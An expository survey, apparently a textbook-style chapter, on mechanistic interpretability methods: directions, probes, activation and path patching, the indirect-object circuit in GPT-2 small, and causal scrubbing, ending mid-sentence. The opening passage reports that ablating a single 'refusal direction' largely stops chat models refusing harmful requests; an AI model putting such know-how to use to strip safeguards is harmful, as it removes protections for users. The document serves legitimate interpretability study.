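# From directions to circuits in language-model interpretability

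## Directions, components and circuits

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks compute their outputs. Researchers record the numbers inside a network while it runs, change some of them, and measure what happens to the output. In a language model, these numbers form vectors, one at each layer for every token (a word or piece of a word) in the text. A single direction in that vector space is often important to the model's behavior. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 chat models and found a direction in each whose removal largely stopped the model from refusing harmful requests.

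Such evidence is a direction-level finding. Changing the direction changes the behaviour, but the experiment does not show which parts of the network produce the direction or depend on it. Identifying those parts requires a circuit. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines a circuit as a subgraph of the model's computation, whose nodes are components or learned features and whose edges are the flows of information between them.

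### The residual stream and what adds to it

Nearly all the models in question are transformers. A transformer first turns each token into a vector, its embedding, and then runs the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer contains several attention heads and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). No layer replaces the vector it receives. It computes something from the vector and adds the result back in. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total at each token position the residual stream. Leaving normalisation aside for now, the stream after layer $\ell$ is

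$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\Big(\sum_{r}\text{head}_{k,r} + \text{MLP}_k\Big),$$

where $h_0$ is the embedding and $r$ runs over the heads of a layer. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix converts the stream into logits, one score for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns those scores into probabilities for the next token.

The residual stream does no processing itself. Components read from it by linear projection and write to it by addition, and whatever one writes stays there unless a later one cancels it. An attention head works with only 64 or 128 dimensions in many models, while the stream can have thousands, so two heads can easily write to subspaces that do not overlap. The stream's individual coordinates have no special status, because one could rotate the whole space, and all the matrices that read from or write to it, without changing the model's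 behaviour. This is why researchers look for directions in the stream instead of inspecting individual coordinates.

Attention heads move information between positions. For a destination position $i$ and source positions $j$, and omitting a constant scaling factor, a head computes

$$A_{ij} = \operatorname{softmax}_j\big(x_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, x_j\big), \qquad \text{head}(x)_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j .$$

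The matrix product $W_Q^\top W_K$ is the central part of the QK (query-key) circuit, which determines how strongly each position attends to each earlier one. The product $W_O W_V$ is part of the OV (output-value) circuit, which determines what the head copies from a position it attends to. Elhage and colleagues found a consequence of this split in one-layer models without MLPs. If a single head makes "mind" more likely after "keep … in" and "bay" more likely after "keep … at", it must also promote "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind", because what it copies from "keep" does not depend on whether the current word is "in" or "at".

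An MLP works on each position separately. Its standard form is $W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2$, where $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function that, roughly, passes positive numbers and suppresses negative ones. Each entry of the hidden vector $\sigma(W_1 h + b_1)$ is a neuron. A neuron's activation depends on the dot product of $h$ with its row of $W_1$, and the neuron adds its column of $W_2$, scaled by that activation, to the stream. Because $\sigma$ is nonlinear, an MLP's matrices can't be combined into one linear map, unlike a head's matrices once its attention weights are fixed.

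### Finding a direction and testing it

The strength of a direction at a position is the projection $d^\top h$, a single number, where $d$ is a vector of length one in that direction. The simplest way to find a useful $d$ is the difference of means, which averages the activations at one layer over each of two contrasting sets of prompts and subtracts one average from the other. Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, did this with templated film reviews ("I thought this movie was …") filled with either positive or negative adjectives.

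The other common method is to train a linear probe, a classifier such as $1/(1+e^{-w^\top a})$ that uses the activation $a$ to distinguish the two sets, and take its normalised weight vector $w$ as the direction. Alain and Bengio introduced the name in a 2017 paper that, according to *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), established probing as a diagnostic tool. On the film reviews, the two methods gave nearly the same direction in the first layer of GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model. The cosine similarity between their directions was 0.99, compared with less than 0.01 between either one and a random direction.

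Researchers then test the direction by intervening on it, usually in one of these ways:

| Intervention | New activation |
|---|---|
| Addition (steering) | $h + \alpha d$ |
| Directional ablation | $h - (d^\top h)\,d$ |
| Directional patching | $h + (d^\top h_{\text{source}} - d^\top h)\,d$ |

Addition moves the activation along $d$ by a chosen amount $\alpha$, and researchers call the added vector a steering vector. If the shift is too large, the result is unlike any activation the model normally produces. Ablation sets the activation's strength along $d$ to zero. Zero need not be a neutral value, so some researchers use an average instead. Directional patching replaces only the strength along $d$, using the value from a run on a different input, so the new value is at least one that the model has produced.

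Tigges and colleagues patched sentiment directions in Pythia-1.4b, an open research model, and reported results from the best layer for each method. Patching the difference-of-means direction reversed the model's preferred answer in 82% of the templated reviews, and patching the probe direction did so in 86%; a random direction never did. On real review sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, both figures fell to about 17%, compared with 0.6% for a random direction. The model therefore does use something these directions carry, but the results on templated reviews overstate their effect on real text.

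### Why a probe alone shows only correlation

A probe can succeed on information that has no effect on the output. The appendix to *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) gives a minimal example. A network receives three numbers $i$, $j$ and $k$, and has three hidden units holding $i+j$, $i+j+k$ and $k$. The output weights are 0, 1 and 0. A probe on the first unit recovers $i+j$ perfectly, but changing that unit does not affect the output, which comes entirely from the second unit.

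The same thing happens in real models. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, fitted probes for people's year of birth to Meta's Llama-2-7B. An ordinary least-squares probe had the lowest error on the data used to fit it (0.07, against 0.25 for a regularised probe). They then patched the strength along each probe's direction from one person's prompt into another's. With the least-squares direction, the squared error between the decade the model predicted and the source person's decade was 13.7, the same as with no intervention. The regularised direction reduced it to 7.1.

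Their explanation is short enough to give. Split the activations into uncorrelated principal components. The weight a probe puts on a component is

$$w = \frac{c}{\sigma_v^2 + \lambda/n},$$

where $c$ is the component's covariance with the target, $\sigma_v^2$ its variance, $n$ the number of examples and $\lambda$ the strength of regularisation. With $\lambda = 0$, a component that barely varies can get an enormous weight from a tiny accidental covariance. Testing the birth-year probe on held-out people would have exposed it, since its error there jumped to 0.38. But in a toy transformer Emneby and colleagues found an unregularised probe that also won on held-out data and still had almost no effect when they intervened.

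A direction that steers a model can still mix features that strongly affect its answers with features that matter much less. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) started from a truth probe in Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct whose direction was already known to affect behaviour. They broke the activations into features with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few learned directions. Of the 16 features best aligned with the probe, only two were among the 16 to which the model's true-or-false answer was most sensitive. Removing 16 features that ranked high on both alignment and sensitivity flipped 13% of answers, against 6% for 16 that ranked high only on alignment and 1% for random ones. The gap between the first two groups was narrower (12% against 8.5%) when they chose features on half the data and tested on the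 other half, so the effect is real but perhaps smaller than in the first comparison.

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) advises using probes only to generate hypotheses, and confirming those hypotheses by intervention. A failed linear probe is also weak evidence that the information is absent, since it may be present in a form that only a nonlinear probe can recover.

### Activation patching

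Directional patching is a narrow version of activation patching, an older technique that replaces a component's whole output. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains the older technique with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The usual metric is the logit difference, here the logit for "Rome" minus the logit for "Paris".

Suppose the difference is +4 on the Colosseum prompt (the clean run) and −3 on the Louvre prompt (the corrupted run). These numbers are invented, but the steps are standard. We run the clean prompt and save the output of one MLP. We then run the corrupted prompt, replace that MLP's output with the saved one, and let the later layers run as usual. If the difference rises from −3 to +2, the patch has recovered 5 of the 7 points that separate the two runs. Patching from the clean run into the corrupted run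 is called denoising, and it tests whether an activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour.

Noising does the reverse. It inserts the MLP's saved output from the Louvre prompt into the Colosseum run and measures how much of the +4 remains, which tests whether the clean activation is necessary. The two tests can give different results for the same component. If the noised run still gives +3, the MLP was sufficient but hardly necessary, perhaps because another component supplies the same information.

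Heimersheim and Nanda give a made-up circuit that shows the opposite disagreement. The model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" using a head that copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace" and a neuron that fires when both words are present there. Noising either the head or the neuron breaks the behaviour. Denoising the neuron restores it fully, because the neuron's saved output already includes the effect of earlier components. Denoising the head alone restores nothing, because "Peace" is still missing from the corrupted prompt, so a researcher who ran only the denoising test would miss the head.

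The choice of prompts matters as much as the direction of the patch. Replacing the Colosseum with the Louvre locates components that handle the landmark, while patching from an Italian version of the sentence would locate components that handle the language. Noising is also known as resample ablation because the replacement comes from a run on another input. Zero ablation and mean ablation are less selective. They replace a component's output with zeros or with its average over a dataset, which removes everything the component carried.

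*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) recommends the logit difference as the metric, partly because it can detect components that work against the right answer. Probabilities are more awkward to use because adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting value. The logit difference can also mislead, since a patch that merely damages the model may lower the wrong answer's logit and look like a partial recovery.

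### Adding up a direction

The residual stream is a sum and projection is linear, so the strength of a direction is a sum as well:

$$d^\top h_\ell = d^\top h_0 + \sum_{c} d^\top o_c ,$$

where $o_c$ is the output of component $c$ at that position. Arditi and colleagues used these projections, under the name direct feature attribution, to pick out the heads that write most strongly to the refusal direction. The logit difference is a special case, with the direction given by the unembedding vector for "Rome" minus the one for "Paris".

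Here is an invented example, with a three-dimensional stream, two heads in one layer, an MLP after them, and $d = (0.6,\ 0.8,\ 0)$.

| Written by | Vector | Projection onto $d$ |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | (1, 0, 2) | 0.6 |
| Head A | (2, 1, −1) | 2.0 |
| Head B | (−1, 0.5, 3) | −0.2 |
| MLP | (0.5, 1, 0) | 1.1 |
| Total | (2.5, 2.5, 4) | 3.5 |

Head A looks like the main writer. Head B writes the longest vector, but almost none of it lies along $d$, and from these numbers one would expect removing Head B to raise the strength to 3.7.

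Suppose the MLP has a single neuron, whose activation is the amount by which the third coordinate exceeds 3, and which adds $(0.5, 1, 0)$ times that activation. With both heads, the third coordinate is 4, so the activation is 1. Zero-ablating head B lowers the coordinate to 1, so the neuron does not fire and the strength of $d$ falls to 2.6. Zero-ablating head A raises the coordinate to 5 and the activation to 2, and the strength of $d$ is also 2.6. The two heads therefore have the same total effect, although their projections are 2.0 and −0.2. The sum is exact, but it counts only what each component writes directly, so it attributes to the MLP a contribution that depended on head B.

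The example also omits normalisation. Before each component reads the stream, most transformers apply layer normalisation, which subtracts the vector's mean and divides by its spread. Elhage and colleagues point out that everything except the division can be folded into neighbouring weights. The division rescales all contributions by the same factor, which depends on the whole vector. In the example, ignoring the mean, the strength relative to the vector's length is 3.5/5.3, or about 0.66. If a further component wrote $(0, 0, 4)$, its projection onto $d$ would be zero and the sum would still be 3.5, but the relative strength would fall to 0.40. A component can therefore weaken a direction in the input to later layers without writing along that direction.

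### What a direction-level finding leaves open

Once patching has shown that a direction changes behaviour, we can ask which components write it and which input tokens it comes from. The projection sum identifies the components that write it directly, but misses indirect contributors such as head B. A head's output is a sum over source positions, so we can split its projection into terms $A_{ij}\, d^\top W_O W_V x_j$ to see which tokens supply the direction. This does not explain why the QK circuit attended to those tokens.

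It is harder to determine which components read the direction, because no comparable sum exists on the reading side. A later head may use the direction in its queries, keys or values, and an MLP neuron may respond to it only in combination with something else. A component whose weights line up with $d$ could respond to it, but testing whether it does on a given prompt requires an intervention. Ordinary patching doesn't isolate the route, because a change to one component reaches everything downstream. Path patching addresses this problem by confining the patch to chosen connections.

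Researchers must also work out what the components compute. A head that writes a sentiment direction might be copying it from an adjective, or combining several words into a judgment that was not represented at any earlier position. Barez and colleagues also caution that a direction that steers refusal need not be the only way the model represents refusal, and that other equally important structures may remain unidentified.

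## 2021–2022: The first language-model circuit and path patching

Tracing a circuit through a language model requires knowing how an attention head can affect another head in a later layer. Elhage and colleagues worked this out in 2021 for transformers with at most two layers and no MLPs.

### How attention heads compose

A head forms a query, $W_Q x_i$, from the residual stream at the position it writes to. It forms a key, $W_K x_j$, and a value, $W_V x_j$, from each position it can attend to. The stream includes the output of earlier heads, which can therefore change a later head's query (Q-composition), keys (K-composition) or values (V-composition). Q- and K-composition affect where the later head attends, and V-composition affects what it copies. Two heads joined by V-composition behave like a single head with attention pattern $A^{h_2}A^{h_1}$ and OV matrix $W_{OV}^{h_2}W_{OV}^{h_1}$,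 where $W_{OV} = W_O W_V$. Q- and K-composition don't simplify in this way.

The standard example is the induction circuit, which continues a repeated sequence. In the text "Ana Lopez called, and then Ana", with one token per word, a first-layer head called the previous-token head attends from each position to the one before it. At "Lopez", it therefore writes information about "Ana" into the residual stream. A second-layer head, the induction head, computes its key at "Lopez" partly from that information (K-composition). At the second "Ana", the induction head's query matches this key, so the head attends to "Lopez" and its OV circuit raises the logit for "Lopez" as the next token. A map of the induction head's attention would show the jump from the second "Ana" to "Lopez", but not the previous-token head that makes it possible.

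Elhage and colleagues tested this account on random tokens repeated three times, where ordinary word statistics are no help. The induction heads still attended to the token that had followed the previous occurrence. They also looked for composition in the weights alone. For K-composition, their measure was

$$\frac{\lVert W_{QK}^{h_2}\, W_{OV}^{h_1}\rVert_F}{\lVert W_{QK}^{h_2}\rVert_F\ \lVert W_{OV}^{h_1}\rVert_F},$$

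where $W_{QK} = W_Q^\top W_K$ and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The ratio is large when the later head's keys depend on the directions in which the earlier head writes. At first the plot seemed to show just one first-layer head composing with the induction heads, and nothing else of note. The team later found a bug in the code behind it. The corrected plot keeps that link but has more composition, and two of the induction heads also rely on a head that attends to the last several tokens.

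*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) defines an induction head by two behaviours, prefix matching (attending to the token after an earlier copy of the current one) and copying. *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (2024) explains that a head can also do prefix matching by Q-composition. An earlier head finds the previous copy of the current token and writes that copy's position into the residual stream, and the induction head uses this position in its query.

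### The indirect-object circuit

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, extended these ideas from toy models to GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and an MLP. They studied indirect object identification, the task of continuing a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store ..." with "Mary". They generated such sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Over 100,000 examples, GPT-2 small gave the correct name a higher logit than the other name 99.3% of the time, and the mean logit difference was 3.56.

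A simple way to solve the task is to find all the names, discard any that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. Wang and colleagues concluded that 26 heads, in seven classes, carry out something close to this procedure. In a label such as 9.6, the first number is the layer and the second is the head, both counted from zero.

| Class | Heads | Attends from → to | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
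| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | token after first "John" → first "John" | Copies information about "John" one place forward |
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | second "John" → first "John" | Writes the position of the earlier copy |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | second "John" → token after first "John" | Supplies the same information by another route |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | last token → second "John" | Reduces the name movers' attention to "John" |
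| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | last token → "Mary" | Raises the logit for "Mary" |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | last token → "Mary" | Lowers the logit for "Mary" |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | last token → varies | Compensates when the name movers are missing |

The S in "S-inhibition" stands for the subject, here John. Duplicate-token and induction heads detect, at the second "John", that the name has occurred before and where. The S-inhibition heads then move that information to the last token, where it enters the name movers' queries by Q-composition and turns their attention away from "John", so they copy "Mary" instead.

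### Path patching, run by run

Ordinary activation patching can't show whether an attention head such as 7.3 affects the logits directly or through a name mover head. Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to separate these routes.

The method needs a sender (one head), a receiver (the query, key or value input of later heads, or the final state of the residual stream) and two prompts. The original prompt is a normal sentence from the task. The new prompt has the same template but three unrelated names, as in "When Alice and Tom went to the store, Paul gave a drink to", so that no name repeats and no answer is correct. There are four runs:

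1. Run the model on the new prompt and save every activation.
2. Run it on the original prompt and save every activation.
3. Run the original prompt again, with the sender's output replaced by its value from the new prompt. Freeze every other head at its value from run 2, but recompute the MLPs and layer normalisation. Record the value that the receiver would now take.
4. Run the original prompt once more, changing only the receiver, which gets the recorded value. Recompute everything after it and compare the logit difference with the one from run 2.

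Freezing the heads in run 3 blocks any route from the sender to the receiver through a third head. In run 4 the later heads are not frozen, because the aim is to measure how much the change at the receiver affects the answer. The recorded value usually differs from the value either prompt produces on its own, because only one sender was changed. Wang and colleagues averaged the results over more than 200 pairs of prompts.

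In an invented example with three nodes, head A outputs $a$, a later head B outputs $b = a/2$, and the logit difference is $L = a/2 + 2b$, so A affects $L$ both directly and through B. On the original prompt $a = 4$, and on the new prompt $a = 0$.

| Run on the original prompt | $a$ | $b$ | $L$ | Fall in $L$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | 4 | 2 | 6 | – |
| Ordinary patch of A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
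| Path from A to the output, B frozen | 0 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Path from A to B, then B to the output | 4 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

Ordinary patching gives the total effect, 6. Path patching divides it into a direct effect of 2 and an effect of 4 through B. These add up exactly because this example is linear. If the logit difference were the product $ab$ instead, it would start at 8, and each of the three patches would reduce it to zero. The direct effect and the effect through B would then each be 8, which adds up to 16, twice the total effect. Because real models are nonlinear, their path effects can't be treated as shares of the total effect.

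A "direct" path in this work passes through no other attention head, but it may pass through any number of MLPs. If B were an MLP, run 3 would recompute it instead of freezing it, so $b$ would fall to 0 along with $a$, and the procedure would report a direct effect of 6. Later researchers extended path patching into a general language for stating hypotheses about circuits, in which one can freely choose the permitted routes. *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a looser version that freezes no other components. Its score for a pair of heads includes routes through anything in between, so it does not establish that the two heads communicate directly.

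In *The Same But Different*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024) call path patching the most widely accepted technique in the field, but warn that the circuit it finds depends heavily on how researchers define the prompt pairs. Wang and colleagues' new prompts removed both the correct name and the repetition. If a pair changed only which of the two names repeats, both prompts would still contain a repetition, so path patching might miss a head that detects repetition regardless of which name is repeated.

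### From the logits back to the names

Wang and colleagues started at the output and worked backwards. They tried every head as the sender, with the final residual stream at the last token as the receiver. Only a few heads in the last layers had a large effect. Patching heads 9.6, 9.9 or 10.0 lowered the logit difference sharply, while patching 10.7 or 11.10 raised it.

Path patching shows that a head matters but not what it does, so each step also needed separate tests. The first three heads attended strongly to the indirect object, with an average attention probability of 0.59. The more a head attended to a name, the further its output projected onto that name's unembedding vector (the correlation was above 0.81). To test whether the heads copy names in general, Wang and colleagues took the residual stream at a name's position after the first MLP, multiplied it by a head's OV matrix and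 converted the result to logits. The name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time for each of the three heads, compared with less than 20% for an average head. When they reversed the sign of the OV matrix, the name was in the top five 98% of the time for the two negative heads and 12% for an average head. It is unclear why a model would have heads that work against the right answer. The researchers speculate that these heads hedge the prediction, which would limit the loss when the model is wrong.

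They next looked for what makes the name movers attend to "Mary" and not "John". They searched only for effects through the name movers' queries, arguing that the values appeared simply to copy tokens and that "Mary" comes too early in the sentence for its key to contain much about the task. This reasoning is plausible, but they did not test the keys or values. Heads 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10 stood out. When they patched the paths from all four at once, the name movers attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary".

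These S-inhibition heads could be passing on the name "John", the place where it first occurred, or both. Wang and colleagues built altered sentences that changed one kind of information while keeping the other, and used ordinary activation patching to insert the heads' outputs from those sentences. The logit difference started at 3.55. Inverting the name signal reduced it to 1.77, inverting the position signal reduced it to −0.99, and inverting both gave −3.16, almost a mirror image of the normal preference. A simple formula fits the results with a mean error of 7% of the starting value:

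$$L \approx 2.31\, S_{\text{pos}} + 0.99\, S_{\text{tok}},$$

where $S_{\text{pos}}$ is 1 for the original position signal and −1 for the inverted one, and $S_{\text{tok}}$ is 1, 0 or −1 for an original, unrelated or inverted name. Position is thus the stronger signal. It seems to be relative, because longer opening phrases that kept the distance between the two copies of "John" the same had no effect. The researchers did not work out how the heads encode either signal.

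The S-inhibition heads attend to the second "John", so they must get the position of the first from something already written there. Using path patching to the S-inhibition heads' values, the researchers found four heads. Heads 0.1 and 3.0 attend from the second "John" to the first, while 5.5 and 6.9 attend to the token after the first, as induction heads do. Altering only the position information in these four heads' outputs reduced the logit difference by at least 88% of the drop caused by patching the S-inhibition heads themselves. Changing the name while keeping the position caused less than 8% of that drop. Three other heads with blurrier attention patterns (0.10, 5.8 and 5.9) acted through the S-inhibition heads' keys.

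If heads 5.5 and 6.9 are induction heads of the kind Elhage and colleagues described, they should depend on previous-token heads through their keys. Path patching to those keys, at the token after the first "John", identified heads 2.2 and 4.11, which attend to the previous token on random text more consistently than any other heads in the model. Path patching to the induction heads' queries found nothing significant, which is evidence against the Q-composition version here.

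Induction heads normally raise the logit of the token they attend to, but in this circuit their output acts as a pointer to a position. Wang and colleagues did not investigate how that works, and they did not check the weights of the duplicate-token heads. A larger gap is that the model also needs computation in the MLPs, which the list of 26 heads does not describe. Knocking out the first MLP reversed the sign of the logit difference. Knocking out any other single MLP had little effect, but knocking out all the later ones together lowered the logit difference to −1.1.

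### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

To test the circuit as a whole, Wang and colleagues mean-ablated every head outside it, averaging over sentences that used the same template but contained three different names. A name repeats in every normal task sentence, so averaging over those would have preserved the information that a name was repeated. They left the MLPs active.

Let $F(C)$ be the average logit difference when only circuit $C$ is intact, and $F(M)$ the figure for the full model. For faithfulness they measured

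$$|F(M) - F(C)|,$$

which should be small. It was 0.46, or 13% of $F(M) = 3.56$, so the circuit kept 87% of the full model's performance.

A circuit can be faithful and still leave out half of what the model does. Imagine two identical circuits running in parallel, where either one alone is enough to produce the answer. Finding just one would give perfect faithfulness. The completeness criterion exposes the omission by damaging the circuit and the model in the same way. For every subset $K$ of the circuit's heads,

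$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

should be small, where $\setminus K$ means with $K$ also knocked out. If $K$ is the whole of the circuit that we found, nothing is left of it, while the model still succeeds with the other one.

There are too many subsets to check them all. Ten random subsets gave small gaps, and so did removing whole classes of heads. But a greedy search that added heads one at a time to widen the gap reached 3.09, or 87% of the model's normal logit difference. One of the sets it found contained two name movers, two induction heads and a previous-token head. Because the sets mixed classes, the researchers could not say what the circuit was missing. This is the most serious failure of their explanation, and they report it plainly.

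The last criterion, minimality, asks whether every head deserves its place. For each head $v$ there should be some set $K$ of other heads in the circuit for which

$$|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)|$$

is large. The set $K$ is necessary because one head's contribution can be invisible while similar heads remain. All 26 heads passed, but the bar was low, at 1% of the full model's logit difference. With the other two duplicate-token heads removed, head 0.1 made the difference between 0.60 and 1.90. Head 9.0, a backup, made the difference between 0.41 and 0.45. The absolute value also hides an oddity. With the other two name movers already gone, removing head 9.6 raised the logit difference, from 1.91 to 2.11, although its supposed role is to promote the right name.

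A comparison with a smaller circuit shows that faithfulness alone establishes little. Removing the backup heads, the negative heads and the three less clear-cut heads leaves 13 heads, half the full number. This smaller circuit matched the model more closely than the full circuit did, with a gap of only 0.1. But it did much worse on completeness tests using random subsets and whole classes of heads, which is the main evidence that the extra heads belong in the circuit. The two circuits failed about equally badly under the greedy search.

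The size of a circuit also depends on the criterion used to define it. In November 2026, *The price of knowing how a network computes* reported the smallest sufficient set of heads for the same task in GPT-2 small. On that paper's score, no single head exceeds 0.073 and no pair exceeds 0.466, but three of the four S-inhibition heads together pass a threshold of 0.9. A smallest sufficient set can leave out heads that contribute to the task, which a complete circuit should include.

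Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to predict mistakes. If the model relies on repetition to rule out "John", repeating "Mary" as well should cause errors. When they added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the model gave the wrong name a higher probability 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. With an extra sentence about John instead, as a control, the error rate was 0.4%. They concede that one could have found such examples without knowing the circuit.

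### The same heads on other tasks

One task with templated sentences is narrow evidence about a model, and a separate circuit for every task would not explain much. In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) tested whether circuits for different tasks share components. They first reproduced the indirect-object circuit in the larger GPT-2 Medium. Unlike the negative heads in the original circuit, the one in GPT-2 Medium helped the model, because it attended to the repeated name and lowered that name's logit.

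Merullo and colleagues then traced a second task, Colored Objects. A prompt might list a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, then end with a question about the pencil's colour. The same kinds of heads detected the repeated word ("pencil") and copied the answer. Of the 32 heads in this circuit, 25 (78%) were also in the indirect-object circuit, though this figure depends on a cutoff, since the researchers counted the most important 2% of heads at each stage. The main change was in the middle of the chain, where three "content gatherer" heads brought information about the object in question to the last token, in place of the S-inhibition heads that steered the name movers away from a wrong answer.

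Overlap alone doesn't prove that the shared heads interact in the same way, so Merullo and colleagues intervened on them. GPT-2 Medium got only 49.6% of the colour questions right, although it always answered with one of the three colours offered. Its three inhibition heads were active but spread their attention over all the colours. When the researchers forced these heads and the negative head to attend only to the two wrong colours, accuracy rose to 93.7%. The intervention requires knowing the right answer in advance, so it tests the mechanism but can't be used to improve the model. The negative head lowers the logit of whatever it attends to, so its contribution to the gain is unsurprising. The inhibition heads provide better evidence, because changing them alone raised accuracy to 81.5%, and the heads that copy the answer attended less to the wrong colours, as expected from the indirect-object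 circuit.

Not every task shares these components. Merullo and colleagues also traced the circuit for a task that requires an end year later than a given start year. Only three of its 18 components also belonged to the indirect-object circuit, and MLPs did most of the computation. Reuse across languages looks stronger. Using path patching, Zhang and colleagues found largely the same classes of heads in GPT-2 small and a separately trained Chinese model with the same architecture. Instead of negative name movers, the Chinese model had heads that lower the logit of the repeated name.

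Researchers still search for circuits in this way. Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, studied prompts that describe the contents of seven boxes, change them ("Put the watch into Box 1") and then ask what one box contains. In CodeLlama-13B, a model from Meta trained on code, they patched every head and ranked the heads by their effect on the probability of the right object. They kept those above the point where the ranking levels off, and used that group as the receivers in the next search. Repeating this gave four groups:

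- Group A attends from the last token to the right object and raises its logit.
- Group B attends from the last token to the box number in the question, and supplies the object's position to group A's queries.
- Group C attends from that box number to its earlier mention, and passes the position on to group B's values.
- Group D, at the earlier mention, collects the position from the phrase that put the object in the box.

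The groups are much larger than those in GPT-2 small. The circuit for objects in the opening description has groups of 45, 26, 25 and 10 heads, and the circuit for objects added by a "put" instruction has groups of 37, 20, 40 and 21. The two circuits share many heads in groups A and B but few in C and D. Yet when Tang and colleagues swapped one group at a time between the circuits, group D was the most interchangeable. Different heads can evidently perform the same function, so an overlap figure like Merullo and colleagues' 78% can understate how much two circuits have in common. The results cover only the first object the model names, because the model gave the complete answer to just 19% of the "put" prompts.

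For "remove" instructions, they found no specific circuit. Patching is poorly suited to explaining why a model does not name an object, and many altered prompts would make no sense, such as one that removes an object that was never there. They trained probes instead and found a signal at the object's own token that marks it as removed. Erasing that signal in early layers made the model name the object again. Because the signal is tied to the object and not to the box, they predicted that an instruction to remove a hat from the wrong box would also make the model omit the hat from the right box. CodeLlama-13B made that mistake 84% of the time. They predicted the error without knowing which heads read the signal.

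## 2022–2025: Testing circuit claims and automating the search

Faithfulness, completeness and minimality test whether researchers have listed the right heads, but not whether they have correctly described what each head does. Wang and colleagues supported those descriptions with separate experiments for each class of heads. Other researchers wanted a general method for trying to disprove any precise description of a circuit.

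### Causal scrubbing

In 2022, Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on AI safety, introduced one such test in *Causal Scrubbing*. A hypothesis consists of a graph of the model's computation, a simpler graph of the proposed algorithm, and a map from the nodes of the simpler graph to nodes of the model. If the hypothesis is right, many activations should be interchangeable. Causal scrubbing simultaneously swaps as many of them as the hypothesis allows and measures how much of the model's performance remains.

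Suppose a network receives three numbers. The hypothesis is that node A checks whether the first exceeds 3, node B checks the second, and node D checks whether A or B succeeded, while the third number and node C are irrelevant. On the input (5, 6, 7), we should be able to replace A's activation with its activation on (8, 0, 4), because 5 and 8 both exceed 3. C's activation can come from any input. The full procedure works backwards:

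1. Pick a reference input and start at the output node.
2. For each node that feeds into it and has a role in the hypothesis, draw a random input that gives that node the same hypothesised value as the reference input does.
3. For feeding nodes without a role, use their activations on one random input.
4. Repeat from step 2 for each node that has a role, with its newly drawn input as the reference, until the procedure reaches the model's inputs.

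Redwood Research tried this on a small transformer that classifies strings of parentheses as balanced or unbalanced. They scored each hypothesis on a scale where 100% is the model's normal loss and 0% is its loss with shuffled labels. The basic hypothesis specified what three heads check. Adding an account of where two of the heads get their information gave a score of 88%. Adding one for only the third head gave 84%, and adding both gave 72%. More specific hypotheses permit more swaps, so they have more chances to fail.

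The standard account of induction did worse, recovering 35% of the performance in a two-layer attention-only model. The score rose to 86% after the researchers let the induction heads match three consecutive tokens instead of one, let their queries and values use first-layer output at the current position, and separately treated three heads that attend to repeated tokens.

A low score is evidence against a hypothesis, but a high score doesn't establish it. Scrubbing can't distinguish two features that always coincide in the data. If the only numbers in the example were 1 and 8, "greater than 3" and "even" would pass equally well. A hypothesis can also score too highly if it omits components that work against the right answer, such as the negative name movers, because scrambling them may improve the loss and hide errors elsewhere.

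Intermediate scores are hard to interpret. A Redwood Research author later wrote, "I don't really know what those numbers mean." Another comment under the post describes the work's main contribution as negative results about interpretability, which led the group to abandon the field a few months later.

### Hypotheses about paths

Causal scrubbing can also be slow, because it may visit a node once for every path from that node to the output. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) tests a simpler kind of hypothesis, which divides the paths through the model into important and unimportant ones without describing what any node computes. Testing such a hypothesis requires only two inputs at a time.

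Take a network with two layers, $f_0$ and $f_1$, each of which adds its output to the stream:

$$G(x) = f_1\big(f_0(x) + x\big) + f_0(x) + x.$$

The input occurs four times, once for each path to the output. Giving each occurrence its own label separates the paths:

$$G_T(x_0, x_1, x_2, x_3) = f_1\big(f_0(x_3) + x_2\big) + f_0(x_1) + x_0.$$

Suppose both layers matter but $f_1$ doesn't use what $f_0$ writes. We can test this by setting $x_3$ to a counterfactual input $x_c$ and the other three to the reference input $x_r$. The output, $G_H(x_r, x_c)$, should be the same as $G(x_r)$. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues score a hypothesis by

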